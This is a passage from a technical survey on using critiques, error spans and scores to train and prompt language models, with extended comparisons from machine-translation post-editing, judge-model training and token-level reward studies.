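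| Without token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Token rewards only | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Token-level supervision added less than a point on three tests and slightly lowered the score on the fourth. Token rewards without imitation severely hurt the model's performance in mathematics, where it had started at 56.63 on GSM8k. Chen and colleagues think the model couldn't find the right answers by itself among so many possibilities. In this method, which uses no written reasons, the correction therefore contributed much more than the penalties on wrong words.

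In *Text2Grad* (2025), the reward model writes a critique and then labels stretches of the output as positive or negative. The token rewards come only from these labels, though the critique may help the reward model place the labels.

### Learning from the critique token by token

A model can also act as its own teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed one of the methods mentioned earlier that compare a model's predictions with and without feedback in the prompt. For an answer $y$ and feedback $f$, training moves the predictions made without feedback towards those made with it:

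$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \text{stopgrad}\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and "stopgrad" means that the update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. This is equivalent to giving every possible next token $v$ its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

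In the leaflet example, the model gave "ten" a probability of 60%, "three" 30% and "two" 10%. Suppose that the reviewer's comment changes these to 5%, 5% and 90%:

| Next word | Without comment | With comment | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ten" | 60% | 5% | −2.48 | −0.41 |
| "three" | 30% | 5% | −1.79 | about 0 |
| "two" | 10% | 90% | +2.20 | +0.40 |

The push on each word is its current probability times its advantage minus the average advantage, where the average is −1.81. A penalty on "ten" alone would have raised "three" three times as much as "two". With the comment, nearly all of the increase goes to "two", even though the model never wrote it. The critique's correction can therefore change the model's weights without a complete revised text.

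The main test used programming problems, with error messages, failed tests and the model's own successful programs as feedback. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Another approach, which resembles the method of Scheurer and colleagues, was to fine-tune on the successful programs that the teacher wrote after seeing the feedback. It reached only 42.7% and required twice as many generated programs.

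Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the token advantages into one number per program. This version still beat GRPO, although keeping a separate advantage for each token worked better. The feedback therefore helped even when it didn't indicate which tokens to change.

They then varied what the teacher could see:

| Feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
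| A correct program by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

The 5.7-point gain in the third row may come from having feedback on more problems rather than from adding a diagnosis to a correction. The team's standard prompt includes the error message only when the model has no correct program for that problem. The method isn't limited to error messages, since *MulFeRL* (2026) includes a version that uses GPT-4o's written comments as feedback.

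What does this method reward? Shen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, the token rewards for an answer add up to

$$\sum_t r_t = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y)}{P(f \mid x)}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the feedback, or how much more likely the feedback becomes once the answer is known. "Likely" here refers to the association the model makes between feedback in a prompt and the answer that follows, not to what a critic would write about the answer. Otherwise, "the dose is wrong" would be most likely after a wrong dose, and training would reward the error. This interpretation assumes that the model's predictions with and without feedback belong to one consistent probability distribution, which training doesn't guarantee.

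The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is good, which helps explain why stock phrases received high rewards in the earlier coding example. Shen and colleagues' correction raised average accuracy on science and tool-use tasks from 66.0% to 67.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% for OLMo-3-7B.

### When the critique is wrong

The formula also doesn't measure whether the feedback is true. If the reviewer wrongly calls for three tablets and the model follows the critique, "three" gets the positive advantage. A false mark on a correct word only discourages that word, whereas a false critique can also teach a specific wrong replacement.

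Plausible but wrong explanations are common. Treviso and colleagues sorted xTower's explanations by whether the marked text was really wrong and whether human raters found the explanation relevant:

| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| False mark | 27.8% | 26.8% |

Nearly a third of the explanations of real errors were bad. About half of the explanations of false marks were good, often because they said that the text was fine. A critique can therefore cancel a false mark, which a bare span can't do. The other half tended to describe a problem that didn't exist. For example, xTower wrote that a hyphen after the name Balenciaga was "not incorrect but could be seen as stylistically awkward".

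Models also tend to revise text that needs no revision. In the LLMRefine experiments, a plain request to improve every English–German translation lowered the average MetricX score from 83.1 to 78.9. Translations with detected errors improved by 0.1 points, so the others, about three quarters of the total, must have lost about 5.5 points on average. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) criticizes earlier feedback models for mostly commenting on overall quality without checking whether a response needs refinement.

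xTower also did the most good on poor drafts and often made good ones worse. Treviso and colleagues therefore kept a draft if CometKiwi, which needs no reference, scored it highly or preferred it to the correction. With human marks, this raised the English–German score from 81.3 to 82.5, just above translating from scratch.

A model must be able to follow a critique to benefit from it. Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-3 models remove specified offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 38.5% of the sentences exactly right, a model with 6.7 billion got 8.2%, and the smallest got about 1%. Those models date from 2020, but size still mattered in the self-distillation experiments, where the method did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and clearly better on larger models. A model that follows instructions more reliably may also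 follow bad critiques more reliably, but none of these experiments deliberately gave models false critiques.

When the same model writes and critiques, it may also miss its own errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. If the model has learned that the dose is ten drops, its critique will probably approve of ten drops. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that most of 34 leading models failed to improve their own answers substantially over five turns without specific guidance. When Shen and colleagues gave the self-teacher only the model's own reasoning, without a correct solution, accuracy on the programming problems rose to 57.1% and then fell to 26.7%.

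One safeguard is to combine the critique with a reward from an independent test. Hübotter and colleagues took a weighted sum of the two advantages, with 0.9 on the one from GRPO and 0.1 on the one from feedback. This helped the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which interpreted the feedback unreliably, but Qwen3-8B did slightly better with feedback alone. The feedback in that experiment was test results and working programs, so a reviewer's prose might need the independent check more.

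## Is feedback better used in fine-tuning or in a prompt?

A developer can put marked errors or critiques in a prompt or fine-tune a model on them. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) compared the two for a model that edits translations, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared them for a model that judges stories and research plans. Fine-tuning gave the best results in both studies, but its lead over a good prompt was small in the translation study.

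### Three ways to ask for a correction

Ki and Carpuat had LLaMA-2, a family of open language models from 2023, correct other systems' translations from WMT's 2022 contest. They used 1,000 translations for each of three language pairs, and a human annotator had marked one error in each translation.

One of the source sentences is "The newer items are bagged only." The German draft, "Neue Gegenstände werden nur mit Gepäck versehen", means something like "New objects are only provided with luggage." Every prompt contained the source and the draft, and the rest depended on the feedback:

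| Feedback | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | "Improve the translation from English to German without any explanation." |
| Score | The same request, plus "This translation is scored 85 out of 100." |
| Error span | A request to improve the translation based on the errors, plus "There is a major mistranslation error at 'mit Gepäck versehen'." |

The researchers calculated the scores from the human marks, so the score and span prompts reflect the same annotators' judgements. They also tried spans from xCOMET and, for Chinese–English, from InstructScore. They ran each prompt with no worked examples and with ten random ones. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over the three language pairs and converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

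| Feedback | BLEU, no examples | BLEU, ten examples | COMET, no examples | COMET, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare request) | 50 | 54 | 75 | 77 |
| Score | 48 | 53 | 73 | 77 |
| Human spans | 49 | 52 | 73 | 77 |
| xCOMET spans | 51 | 52 | 77 | 79 |

The original drafts averaged 45 on BLEU and 71 on COMET, so every prompt helped. Ki and Carpuat conclude that scores helped least and that spans did about as well as the bare request. But on these averages, human spans did no better than scores, and without examples both did worse than the bare request. The gap was wider for the 13-billion-parameter model, which averaged 77 on COMET with the bare request and 72 with human spans.

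The xCOMET spans look better, but the comparison favours them. xCOMET used a human reference translation to mark the drafts, which nobody would have when translating a new text. It could also mark several errors per sentence, and it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMET.

LLaMA-2 probably made little use of the location of an error. On a sample of 200 English–German translations, it scored 47 BLEU and 71 COMET with the full human annotation. It scored 50 BLEU and 71 COMET when the annotation gave only the severity, and not the location or type of error.

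Error spans did help in some individual cases. In one, a Chinese customer asks a company to waive a monthly fee during an investigation and charge it afterwards, but the draft had "charge my monthly fee until you investigate". LLaMA-2 returned the draft unchanged when given only the quality score, but replaced "until" with "after" when "until" was marked as the error.

### What fine-tuning changed

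Ki and Carpuat then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to edit translations. One version learned from bare requests and others from requests with human spans. The training data had between 13,000 and 22,000 MQM-annotated translations per language pair, plus 3,200 from another dataset. The table gives BLEU and then COMET for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Russian |
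|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 47 / 70 | 45 / 69 | 43 / 73 |
| Prompt with ten examples, bare request | 51 / 73 | 58 / 79 | 53 / 79 |
| Prompt with ten examples, human spans | 51 / 72 | 56 / 79 | 49 / 79 |
| Fine-tuned, bare request | 47 / 72 | 52 / 74 | 46 / 74 |
| Fine-tuned, human spans, one model per pair | 53 / 76 | 56 / 79 | 51 / 80 |
| Fine-tuned, human spans, one model for all pairs | 53 / 76 | 59 / 79 | 52 / 80 |

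After fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 scored 4 to 6 BLEU points higher with error spans than with the bare request when each language pair had a separate model, and 6 or 7 points higher with a shared model. Training therefore seems to have taught LLaMA-2 to use information that had little effect when it was only prompted. It also removed the marked words more often after fine-tuning, although a model can replace one wrong phrase with another.

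The comparison with prompting is much closer. Prompting with ten examples and a bare request, with no errors marked, scored within 1 BLEU point of the best fine-tuned model on English–German and 1 point above it on English–Russian. Fine-tuning was clearly better only on Chinese–English, by 2 BLEU points and 3 COMET points. Fine-tuning on bare requests did worse than prompting with ten bare-request examples on all three language pairs. The 13-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with the shared fine-tuned model ahead of ten bare-request examples by 3, 2 and 0 BLEU points.

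Scores had done worst in the prompting experiments, so Ki and Carpuat didn't fine-tune a model on them. Their study therefore doesn't show whether spans beat scores in fine-tuning. Poor prompting results aren't a good reason to rule scores out, since human spans had done no better in prompts but gave much better results with fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models also received error spans marked by humans during the test. In practice, an automatic annotator would usually have to supply the spans, and its spans often differ from human ones.

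Editing can damage translations that were already correct. When Ki and Carpuat asked the 7-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, to edit 200 error-free English–German translations, the COMET score fell from 88 to 84 when the prompt contained no feedback and to 81 when it included a quality score. The larger model left the quality almost unchanged. They didn't repeat this test with the fine-tuned models.

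### Smoother text and lost nuance

Bilingual raters compared the fine-tuned models' edits with the original drafts. Three raters judged each of 50 translations per language pair. Most ratings for Chinese–English and English–German favoured the edited version. For English–Russian, about 40 of the 150 ratings were negative. Some of those raters said the new translation was more precise Russian but had lost some of the source's nuance.

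An English–German rater described the same trade-off, calling a draft more faithful to the source but too obviously a direct translation. The training data may encourage this trade-off. In the paper's example training item, the annotator marked one word as a minor error, but the corrected translation rewrites most of the sentence.

Fine-tuning could also introduce serious errors. In a survey question reproduced in the paper, the draft translation of the headline "Organisations on high alert as techs race to fix software flaw" correctly began with "Organisationen", but the fine-tuned model replaced that word with "Rüstung" ("armament" or "armour").

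The raters never compared a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, or a request that included error spans with one that didn't. Their judgements support the claim that editing by fine-tuned models usually improved the drafts, but the comparison between training and prompting depends entirely on automatic metrics.

### Prompting newer models

LLaMA-2 is now several generations old, and newer models are better at following instructions. They also write better drafts, so an editor has less to correct.

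Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, tested a chain of newer models on product texts from Amazon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each text, Claude Opus 4.5 marked the errors, and another model edited the draft. The researchers added information to the marking prompt in stages. The table gives COMET scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor:

| Feedback | English–German | English–Chinese |
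|---|---|---|
| No editing | 86.39 | 87.76 |
| MQM error report | 86.47 | 87.97 |
| With detailed guidelines and suggested fixes | 86.57 | 88.86 |
| With similar past translations as well | 89.93 | 90.80 |

The plain error report raised the English–German score by only 0.08 points. Nearly all of the eventual gain came after Opus could consult similar texts the company had already translated. These texts probably supplied the company's preferred terms, which a general model would otherwise lack.

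Some of the gain may reflect closer agreement with the reference translations, because the references and the past translations came from the same collection. CometKiwi scores, which don't depend on references, still rose by 1.84 points for German and 1.59 for Chinese. Wang and Wu also didn't test the past translations without the error marks, so it isn't clear that the marks were necessary.

The choice of editor mattered less with such a detailed report. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, reached 89.53 for German, just below Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason is that Opus had already suggested the corrections, so the editor mainly had to insert them. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest editor, had the highest COMET score for Chinese (91.08), but its edits lowered the CometKiwi score from 81.60 to 79.82.

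Wang and Wu argue for using separate models to mark errors and to edit. When Opus did both jobs in one step, it scored 89.38 for German and 88.70 for Chinese, below the two-step results with Sonnet. But the one-step and two-step setups used different editors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the jobs.

Some developers still fine-tune models for editing. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes how Cohere trained a recent translation model to repair drafts. One system wrote a draft, a stronger model edited it, and GEMBA-ESA scored the quality of both versions. Cohere kept the draft and its complete correction as a training pair only if the edit had improved the score.

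### The WMT 2025 error-correction task

WMT (2025) ran a public test of editing with feedback. For each translation, teams received the source text, a quality score and a list of error spans with severities. They had to improve the translation with as few changes as possible. The test set had 6,000 translations from English into six languages, many by strong language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

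Lavie et al. report the results as the average change in CometKiwi, shown here in points on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Padmanabhan, first entry | Picks the best of several new translations and the draft | +2.0 |
| Phrase, best entry | OpenAI reasoning models edit the draft without the supplied feedback | +0.3 |
| Organisers' editing system | Gemma 3 27B edits the draft using xCOMET's marks | 0.0 |
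| Organisers' translation system | Gemma 3 27B translates the source again | 0.0 |
| Pacifico | xTower explains the errors and Gemini 1.5 Pro corrects them | −0.6 |
| Padmanabhan, second entry | A model fills in blanks where the errors were | −1.1 |

The company Phrase submitted two other sets of edits, which lowered the score by 0.6 and 1.0 points. None of the systems that used the error spans improved the average.

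*Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes the winning method. Up to six open models translated each source text from scratch, and CometKiwi selected either one of their translations or the original draft, keeping the original for nearly half of the texts.

This method was almost certain to raise the official score, because it chose translations with the same version of CometKiwi that WMT used to measure the improvement. If every new translation scored worse than the draft, the system kept the draft, so the score could not fall. Other metrics support only a small improvement. BLEURT rose by 1.0 point, but the translations overlapped slightly less with the references. Padmanabhan calls the method impractical because it needs several complete translations of each text.

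In the fill-in-the-blanks method, a program replaced the words in error spans with blanks, and TowerPlus-9B, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, filled them in. The program did not change drafts that scored 0.90 or higher, and it blanked every marked error in drafts that scored 0.50 or lower. In drafts that scored between those limits, it ignored minor errors if there were more serious ones.

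Some of the damage came from simple formatting failures. In one Japanese translation, the model inserted "HEARTBREAK" in capitals, with the underscores from the blank still around it. The editor was also smaller than many of the models that had written the drafts, so even with an accurate mark, it may have had to solve a problem that a stronger model had got wrong.

Weak drafts were easier to improve. Phrase's best entry gained 3.2 points on English–Icelandic but lost up to 0.6 points on four of the other five language pairs. Lavie et al. note that language models had improved translations from older systems the year before, but now struggled to improve drafts by other language models.

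WMT had announced 130,000 annotated translations as development data, but none of the teams describes fine-tuning an editor on them. The task therefore tested prompting and selection, and a fine-tuned editor might have done better. In 2026, WMT had no error-correction task. Its new third task was to identify translations with no errors, which could help a developer decide what to leave unedited.

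### Teaching a judge with critiques

Ye and Benton used feedback to improve a reward model, or judge, instead of an editor. They wanted to train models on tasks that only an expert can judge well, with the expert grading only a small share of the outputs.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The judge started as a copy of the model being trained.

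Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and served as the maximum possible gain. The researchers then measured how much of it each cheaper method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

Every $R$ is an average score from the expert. For stories, recovering 35% means a gain of about 14 points, and recovering 80% means about 31.

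| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with a rubric | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned, smaller set of critiques | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, larger set of critiques | 100% | 100% |

The expert model wrote a rubric, a list of grading criteria, after comparing ten of its own assessments with the untrained judge's. The rubric helped the Qwen judge considerably but did not improve the Haiku judge. Showing the judge five of the expert's complete assessments worked even less well, because the generator learned to exploit that judge sooner.

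Prompting used 30 to 50 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and most of those it did use went into testing the prompts and checking for over-optimisation. In the story experiment, choosing between candidate rubrics took 800 graded stories, and each check on the generator took another 100.

Fine-tuning needed more assessments than prompting but far fewer than direct training. For stories, the judge recovered about 80% of the gain from direct training with as little as a twentieth of the assessments, and all of it with a third. For research plans, it recovered all of the gain with a tenth. The smallest training set in either experiment started with 3,000 assessments and grew by 1,500 in each later round.

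### Why the judge needs fresh feedback

Ye and Benton give a simple estimate of when a judge is useful. Suppose each training step changes the probability of an output in proportion to the advantage $A_{\text{judge}}$ that the judge gives it. The expert's average score then changes by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the judge tends to prefer the same stories as the expert, the product is positive on average and the stories should improve.

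In practice the estimate was too optimistic, often predicting progress while the expert's scores were falling. Agreement between the judge and the expert also declined during training, as the generator produced stories increasingly unlike those the judge was trained on.

The fine-tuned judges therefore received critiques of the generator's latest stories at regular intervals. To test whether these updates mattered, the researchers restarted the generator's training with judges from different rounds. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the judge that had seen only early stories did not. New rubrics worked less well as updates, and those after the first hardly raised the expert's scores.

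### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

The researchers also fine-tuned a judge using critiques without scores. They put the expert's critique in the judge's prompt, had the judge write its own assessment, and fine-tuned it on that assessment. The judge recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as when the prompt also contained the expert's score. A critique usually makes it fairly clear whether a story is good, so the score may have added little.

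A judge trained only on scores did much worse, even though it had as much data as the judge that recovered the full gain. The generator began to over-optimise against the score-only judge within 200 steps in every round. With critiques, the larger training set allowed 800 steps between updates.

This is weaker evidence for critiques than it seems, because the two judges also worked differently. The one trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other produced a score directly through an added numeric output. The score-only judge's failure could be due to the missing critiques, the missing reasoning or both. A fairer comparison would train a judge to reason before scoring but use only the expert's scores to decide which of its assessments to reinforce.

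Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between runs with the same data. The experts were also language models. Human critiques would probably be shorter and less consistent, and a judge might learn less from them.

### What the choice depends on

The first thing to check is whether feedback will be available when the model is in use. This differs even between methods that involve fine-tuning:

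| Use of the feedback | Needed for training | Needed for each new text |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in an editing model's prompt | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune an editing model to follow it | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune a judge that rewards a generator | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune a generator on marked or revised text | Yes | No |

Ki and Carpuat's best models still need someone to mark the errors in every draft. That may suit a translation agency whose reviewers already do this. A system that has to answer immediately would need an automatic annotator, and each answer would require a draft, a set of marks and a revision. Ye and Benton's generator needs no feedback after training, because what it learned is stored in its weights.

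The choice also depends on how much feedback is available. A prompt can use ten examples, whereas fine-tuning on a small set can do harm. In the story experiment, fine-tuning the judge on a small number of the expert's assessments made it agree less with the expert than before, and reversing this took thousands of assessments. Ki and Carpuat used at least 13,000 annotated translations per language pair. The Yandex team estimated that one expert pass costs about $4.90 per segment. At that rate, marking 13,000 translations would cost about $64,000, and marking ten would cost $49. Ki and Carpuat's texts were probably shorter than Yandex's, so the real costs would be lower, but the ratio would be the same.

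Stronger models seem to need less training to use feedback. LLaMA-2 gained little from detailed marks in a prompt, but in the LLMRefine experiments, the much larger PaLM 2 made better corrections with such marks than with a bare request. The two studies used different marks and texts, so model size may not explain the whole difference. Advice may also help a strong model less if the model does well without it. Haiku's untrained judge recovered 39% of the possible gain, and adding a rubric didn't improve on that, but fine-tuning did.

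Prompts are also easier to update. Wang and Wu chose prompting partly because product vocabulary changes often and frequent retraining is hard to justify. When the preferred translation of a term changes, a developer can replace the old examples in the prompt immediately, but a fine-tuned model may keep using the old translation until it is next trained.

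## When is a single score enough?

Having experts mark errors costs several dollars per segment, while an automatic metric can score every translation a model writes during training. Several recent translation models have improved a great deal from such scores alone, with no feedback on which words were wrong.

### Translation models trained on scores

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. The model had to put its reasoning and its translation inside separate tags, and each output got one reward:

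$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + M & \text{if the format is right} \\ -3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two, with each metric on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the English–Chinese results on WMT24 for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
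| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 41.13 | 69.01 | 75.43 |

The small model matched GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, when the reward included both metrics. But much of the gain didn't require reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentence pairs reached 67.25 on COMETKiwi and 74.29 on xCOMET, so reinforcement learning added only about 2 points to each. When COMETKiwi was the only metric in the reward, BLEU fell by 8 points while xCOMET, a metric related to COMETKiwi, rose by almost 10. The study has no human ratings to show which metric was right.

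*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gets more training signal from a whole-output score by having the model edit its own drafts. For each source sentence, the model writes eight drafts, then eight edited versions of each. COMETKiwi and a word-overlap metric score the edited versions. GRPO compares the eight edits of one draft with each other, and each draft's reward is the average score of its edits.

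Two edits of a Finnish draft show why this helps. They differ in only one word. The edit with "häviöstä" ("loss") scores 1.28, and the one with a misspelled word for "use" scores 0.88. GRPO still gives every word in an output the same advantage. But if these were the only two edits in the group, the updates to the words before the difference would cancel out, because those words have the same context in both edits. The score would therefore mainly affect the word that differs, even though no one marked it.

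The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with their method and with the MT-R1-Zero method, using 72 outputs per example for each. These are the xCOMET scores on WMT24:

| Training | English–Finnish | English–Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.15 | 63.04 |
| MT-R1-Zero method | 69.79 | 68.98 |
| PEGRL | 76.49 | 73.51 |

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, PEGRL's English–Finnish translations won 627 of 998 comparisons with those of the MT-R1-Zero method and lost 361. For Chinese–English, where the researchers trained a much smaller model, Gemini 3 Pro's preferences split almost evenly, 459 to 453. Shen, Zhou and colleagues didn't collect human ratings either.

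Human ratings do exist for Shy-hunyuan-MT, Tencent's entry at WMT25. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe its reward:

$$r = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{xCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek-V3's rating}$$

Tencent used a single quality score to train a translator and then a second model that chooses or combines the translator's five candidate translations. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) reports first place in the automatic ranking for 30 of 31 language pairs. However, xCOMET was part of both the reward and the ranking, and the organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidates.

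Despite its lower human ranking, the system was the best of the entries that kept to WMT's restrictions. Kocmi and colleagues place it in the top group for 10 language pairs in that category. Training on scores can therefore produce a good translator even when the scores overstate its quality. It is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed, because Zheng and colleagues don't report results without it.

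### Spreading a score over the tokens

A developer can also turn a score into token rewards without collecting any error spans. One method uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's final calculation. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give token $t$ the reward

$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,R(x,y)$$

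where $R$ is the score for the whole output and $\alpha_t$ is the token's share of the attention. The last token also gets the remaining $(1-\beta)R$. Since the shares add up to 1, the rewards add up to the original score, and the best possible output stays the same.

The leaflet translation "The patient should take ten drops with food every morning" has a score of −5. If the two wrong words, "ten" and "drops", each get 30% of the attention and the other eight words get 5% each, then with $\beta = 1$ each wrong word gets −1.5 and each correct one gets −0.25. This divides the penalty fairly well.

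But attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the score. If a more lenient reward model gave this translation +4, "ten" would get +1.2 and "patient" only +0.2. The wrong dose would get the largest reward because it had the largest attention weight. *SCAR* (2025) also objects that attention is only a rough guide to importance. It instead uses Shapley values, a game-theory method that divides the score according to how much each piece of text adds to it.

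*RED* (2024) takes the reward model's output before and after each token and uses the difference as the reward:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

These differences can be positive or negative, and they add up to the final score minus a constant for the prompt. The weakness is that reward models usually learn only from finished outputs. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether ordinary reward models could pick the better of two responses from only the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

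His remedy is to train the reward model to predict the final score from any point in the text. The training loss adds two penalties to the usual preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + a \sum_k \big(R_{k-1} - R_k\big)^2 + b \sum_k \big(R_k - R_{\text{final}}\big)^2$$

$R_k$ is the model's output after token $k$. The first penalty discourages jumps in output between neighbouring tokens, and the second discourages distance from the final score. In both, the update treats the later value as fixed. The mean minimizes average squared error, so each output should approach the average final score of texts that begin the same way. PPO's value model makes the same kind of prediction.

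Suppose that half of the translations beginning "The patient should take" score 0 and the other half score −5. The predicted score after those words is −2.5. If the next word is "two", the prediction rises to 0, and if it is "ten", it falls to −5. "Ten" therefore gets a reward of −2.5, and "drops" gets about 0 because the prediction has already fallen. The derived reward can thus locate the error more precisely than a human error span, which would cover both words.

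The largest model's accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with almost no change on finished ones. Nikulkov then used a single network as both reward model and value model in PPO, which reduced peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%. A related version, which trained a small adapter for the value model, produced a generator about as good as ordinary PPO's, winning 33.7% of comparisons and losing 34.3%. Better predictions on unfinished responses therefore saved computing power but didn't improve the generator's answers.

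DPO also produces token rewards. Its loss compares whole outputs, but the log-ratio inside it is a sum over tokens, which gives each token an implicit reward:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If DPO lowers the probability of "ten" from 60% to 20%, the word's implicit reward is $\beta \ln(1/3) \approx -1.1\beta$. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) changed a summary to overstate the seniority of a position and its salary, and the implicit rewards correctly picked out the false words. But this is a single example, and implicit rewards can change during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards at earlier points in training overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end.

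### What human marks add

All of these methods redistribute what a reward model or a DPO-trained model has already learned. If the model hasn't learned that the dose is wrong, no way of dividing its score will put the penalty on "ten". A human annotator can supply that information.

Nikulkov gives some idea of what detailed labels are worth. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find errors in the steps of mathematical solutions. Three models with 8 billion parameters learned without step labels, while a much larger model learned from solutions with a label for each step:

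| Source of the judgement | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 24.7 |
| DPO's implicit rewards | 43.2 |
| Nikulkov's reward model | 44.9 |
| Model trained on step labels, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 |

The step-labelled model is nine times as large as Nikulkov's, so its lead can't be due to the labels alone. Still, the lead is wide, especially on harder problems. The step-labelled model scored 74.3 on an Olympiad-level set, where Nikulkov's scored 34.8. On grade-school problems, the scores were 87.3 and 68.9.

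Token rewards derived from a score also keep the score's balance between faithfulness and fluency. If human annotators have marked error spans and labeled them by type, a developer can change that balance by weighting the types differently.

### Responses, sentences or tokens

Finer-grained rewards can do harm when a reward model learns only from preferences between whole responses. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, trained reward models at three levels of detail on the same preferences. The sentence-level model's reward for each sentence is the change in the model's output from the start of the sentence to its end, multiplied by a learned weight.

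They then trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with each kind of reward and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the answers to 805 prompts. The table shows how often the generator trained with sentence rewards won:

| Opponent's reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| A reward for each token | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| A response-level model's score, split by sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |
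| The sentence rewards, combined into one score | 55.8% | 53.4% |

After the adjustment for length, sentence rewards and a single score are practically tied. With only 805 prompts, the 1.4-point lead could easily be due to chance. Token rewards did clearly worse than sentence rewards on the adjusted figures. Qiu and colleagues suggest that single tokens often carry too little meaning to score. Splitting a response-level model's score by sentence worked badly, probably because, as Nikulkov found, ordinary reward models can't judge unfinished text.

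Nobody marked individual sentences or tokens for this experiment, so it is evidence against inferring token rewards from overall preferences but doesn't test rewards from human error spans.

### All or nothing

The coarsest possible reward is 1 for an answer with no errors and 0 for any other. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses such a reward for factuality. A program retrieves relevant passages from web pages, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction. The main comparison is with VeriScore, which splits the answer into claims and gives the share that the evidence supports. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers:

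| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
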